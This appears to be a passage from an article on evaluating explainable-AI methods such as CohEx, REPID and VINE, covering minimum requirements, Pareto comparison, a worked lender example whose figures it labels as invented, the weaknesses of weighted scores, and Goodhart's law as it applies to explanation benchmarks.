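The same people designed CohEx and most of the measures. CohEx searches for a low homogeneity error and recomputes attributions to improve locality, so it should do well on both. Herbinger and colleagues explain in their GRANITE paper that REPID looks for regions where individual effect curves match the average curve, while CohEx brings SHAP values closer to average effects. The benchmark tests an altered version of REPID on something closer to CohEx's goal. GRANITE's results have a similar limitation, because they measure the disagreement that GRANITE minimises.

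The tasks are also small. One has two features and another has 200 images. The model for the patients is a readable decision tree, so it could have provided a ground truth for the explanations. Meng and colleagues use it only informally, noting that CohEx's groups mostly match the three they had in mind. They do not test whether the explanations predict the model's outputs on new cases, and they report no running times, although they list the time CohEx needs on complex tasks as a limitation.

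The benchmark also includes no users, which is normal in this field. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found human studies in only 128 of 18,254 papers. This matters because a better score may make no difference to a reader. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave 200 people explanations that were 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent correct and asked them to predict a simulated AI's decisions. Not every drop in correctness reduced their understanding. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), which studied professional analysts, none of the standard measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and analysts were less confident with explanations that used fewer features. Combining measures may not help either. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that adding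 more measures often made predictions of people's ratings worse.

### A procedure for choosing

The following steps make the choice explicit:

1. State who will use the explanation and what they will decide with it.
2. Set minimum requirements for that purpose before looking at the scores.
3. Discard any explanation that another one beats on every measure.
4. Examine the trade-offs between the explanations that remain.
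5. Report every measure with its spread, for the discarded explanations too.

If users of the bike-rental explanations need disjoint groups, they cannot use VINE, which would otherwise remain an option because its groups are more stable than CohEx's and more homogeneous than REPID's. CohEx beats one-pass clustering on all four measures, although its lead in group stability is well within the variation between runs. That leaves REPID and CohEx. A city that wants to publish groups others can reproduce should prefer REPID. An analyst who will find the groups once, keep them fixed and study what the model does in each has good reason to prefer CohEx.

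### Matching measures to the purpose

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 experts in explainable AI to rate from 1 to 5 how important each of 12 criteria was for several purposes. The purposes included model improvement, which includes debugging, and auditing, which *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) defines as checking that a system meets fairness, security and privacy standards.

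| Criterion | Model improvement | Auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.54 |
| Stability | 4.27 | 3.83 |
| Openness about the explanation's limits | 4.06 | 4.43 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 4.37 |
| Compactness | 3.42 | 3.03 |

Faithfulness comes first for both auditors and developers. Auditors also need the explanation to cover everything the model does and to show where it fails, while developers can use a partial explanation if it is reliable. Another 32 people, with investing experience, rated the same criteria for auditing and also put faithfulness, openness about failures and completeness at the top. These are opinions from small samples, and Liao and colleagues did not test whether explanations chosen this way led to better audits or fewer bugs. They also use "stability" to mean that similar cases get similar explanations, which is different from finding the same groups again.

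The ratings help an evaluator choose measures but not set minimum requirements. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, few measures come with a clear threshold for a good explanation. An evaluator can derive one from the consequences of a mistake or from a baseline. For example, the evaluator could require a lower error than that of a single explanation for everyone.

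### Discarding explanations that lose on every measure

Step 3 is a Pareto comparison. One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The explanations that no other explanation dominates form the Pareto front. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) recommend this comparison for ranking systems without averaging their scores. They find the first front, remove it, find the next one among the remaining systems, and repeat.

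They tried this on 15 systems for HotpotQA, a test in which a system answers a question and picks out the sentences that support its answer. Ten were real systems, and the researchers built the other five for comparison. Eight of the 15 were on the first front, based on ratings and completion times from 75 people. One of the eight gave random answers with the correct supporting sentences. A system can reach the front by excelling on only one measure, so minimum requirements come before the Pareto comparison.

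Adding measures also makes it less likely that a given explanation will beat another on all of them. If the rankings on different measures were unrelated, this would happen one time in 16 with four measures and one time in 1,024 with ten. It is better to choose a few measures that test different things. In *DocXEval*, for example, three measures of complexity had correlations of 0.54 to 0.66 with each other, so including all three would add less information than including three unrelated measures.

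Tiny differences can also keep an explanation on the front. On the digits, REPID beat VINE on homogeneity, group stability and the change after adding a case. VINE stayed on the front only because its locality error was slightly lower, at 0.0528 against REPID's 0.0531, and both figures varied by about 0.02 between runs. If differences smaller than that variation were treated as ties, VINE would drop off the front.

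Leaving a method out of a comparison for convenience can hide an option that some users would choose. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares methods by explanation quality and running time, and the method it proposes is on the Pareto front in four of six cases. On one dataset, the charts omit a method that took more than three hours, because the others took less than 20 minutes. A slow method still belongs on the front if its explanations are the best, and an auditor might be willing to wait three hours for them.

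### Auditing a lender and debugging its model

Suppose a lender's model gives applicants a score from 0 to 100. Three candidate explanations divide the applicants into groups by their finances and give a simple formula for each group's score, including a term for the applicant's sex. A single formula for everyone would have an error of 9 points. **All figures in this table are invented.** The errors are measured on new applicants whom all three explanations cover.

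| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Coverage | 99% ± 0.3% | 84% ± 2% | 97% ± 0.5% |
| Error in predicting the score (points) | 6.0 ± 0.3 | 3.5 ± 0.4 | 6.8 ± 0.4 |
| Difference in error between women and men (points) | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 2.5 ± 0.6 | 1.1 ± 0.3 |
| Group stability on new samples (ARI) | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.40 ± 0.12 | 0.75 ± 0.06 |
| Change in a group's formula when its members are redrawn (points) | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 1.5 ± 0.3 | 0.9 ± 0.2 |

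An auditor wants to know whether the model scores women lower than men with similar finances. Unequal treatment could affect the people an explanation leaves out, so the auditor requires coverage of at least 95 per cent. The explanation should also fit women and men about equally well, with a difference in error of at most 1.5 points, and have an ARI of at least 0.7 so that another auditor can find the same groups. B fails all three requirements, and A scores better than C on every measure, so the auditor chooses A.

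A's error of 6 points is much larger than B's, but this matters less because the term for sex depends on averages over many people. In a group of 500 women and 500 men, individual errors of 6 points give the difference between the sexes a standard error of 6 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.4 points, so a penalty of 2 points for women would be clearly visible. This calculation assumes that the formula's errors are unrelated to sex, which the limit on the difference in error partly checks. The auditor should also report that 1 per cent of applicants have no explanation.

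An engineer debugging the same model wants to find out why some applicants with good finances get very low scores. Suppose the cause is a fault that takes 20 points from people who have been self-employed for less than a year, and that they make up 3 per cent of applicants. If they all fall into one of A's groups that contains a quarter of all applicants, they are 12 per cent of that group, and the fault lowers its average by only 2.4 points. If they all fall into one of B's groups that contains 4 per cent of all applicants, the fault lowers that group's average by 15 points, and the engineer will notice.

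Only B meets the engineer's two requirements, an error of at most 5 points and a change of at most 2 points when a group's members are redrawn. B's groups often change from one sample to the next, but the engineer can check any suspected fault by altering an application and running the model again. A false lead wastes an hour of work. The engineer can also repeat the search on several samples and follow up all the results. The engineer needs to examine the 16 per cent of applicants whom B does not cover separately, because faults may affect them too.

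### Why a single weighted score hides the decision

Liao and colleagues suggest using their importance ratings as weights and adding up the weighted scores for each purpose. This is quick, but the ratings barely distinguish between the purposes. Across the four criteria closest to measures in the lender table (faithfulness, stability, completeness and compactness), the experts' ratings would give faithfulness a weight of 29 per cent for both debugging and auditing. The largest change is for completeness, from 23 to 28 per cent. Explanation A would score highest for both purposes, so the engineer would get an explanation that hides the fault.

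Adding measures in different units also requires putting them on the same scale. One common method gives the worst candidate 0 and the best 1 on each measure. For the error in predicting the score, B gets 1, C gets 0 and A gets (6.8 − 6.0)/(6.8 − 3.5) = 0.24. On the other five measures, A gets 1 and B gets 0. Suppose the engineer gives the error a weight of 55 per cent and divides the rest among the other measures.

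| Candidates compared | A's total | B's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.24 = 0.58 | 0.55 | A |
| A and B | 0.45 | 0.55 | B |

Removing C, which nobody would choose, reverses the result, even though the other two explanations haven't changed. Without C, A has the largest error, so its score for that measure falls from 0.24 to 0.

Schuff and colleagues show with real systems how much a ranking depends on the choice of score. One of their HotpotQA systems ranked third of 14 by people's usability ratings, seventh by the plain average of the automatic scores, eleventh by a weighted average and twelfth by a score for how well answers and explanations fit together. In a total, a strength can also make up for a serious failure. For example, very stable groups could compensate for formulas that are wrong for women. With minimum requirements, an evaluator has to say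 openly which failures are unacceptable, and others can object.

### When a measure becomes the target

A measure is a weaker test of an explanation once somebody has optimised the explanation, or the model, to do well on it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple case in which a score is the true quality plus an error. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an explanation that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points above average in true quality, and the rest is error. Searching thousands of candidates for the highest score therefore selects partly for errors that raise the score. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the effect is worse, and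 among the top candidates a higher score can even go with lower quality.

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately inflated comprehensiveness, which scores an explanation higher the more the model's confidence drops when the highlighted words are removed. They trained a detector to recognise texts with missing words and set the model's confidence to zero whenever the highlighted words were gone. Predictions and explanations for complete film reviews stayed the same, but comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for one explanation method and from 0.01 to 0.65 for words highlighted at random. LIME scored 0.38 without the trick.

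The same thing can happen gradually without any intention to cheat. Schuff and colleagues compared HotpotQA's main score with people's ratings for systems submitted in successive 12-month periods. The correlation began moderately positive and ended low or negative. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just ten real systems and each period contained few of them.

Explanations optimised for some measures can still do well on others. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) searched directly for explanations that did well on two measures, then tested them on four others. They remained competitive on all but one, and on that one a random explanation did best, which casts more doubt on the measure than on the explanations. Evaluators can likewise keep at least one measure out of the search and use it only for the final comparison. For REPID and CohEx, a removal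 test within each group would work, because it can be applied to lists of attributions and neither method optimises it.
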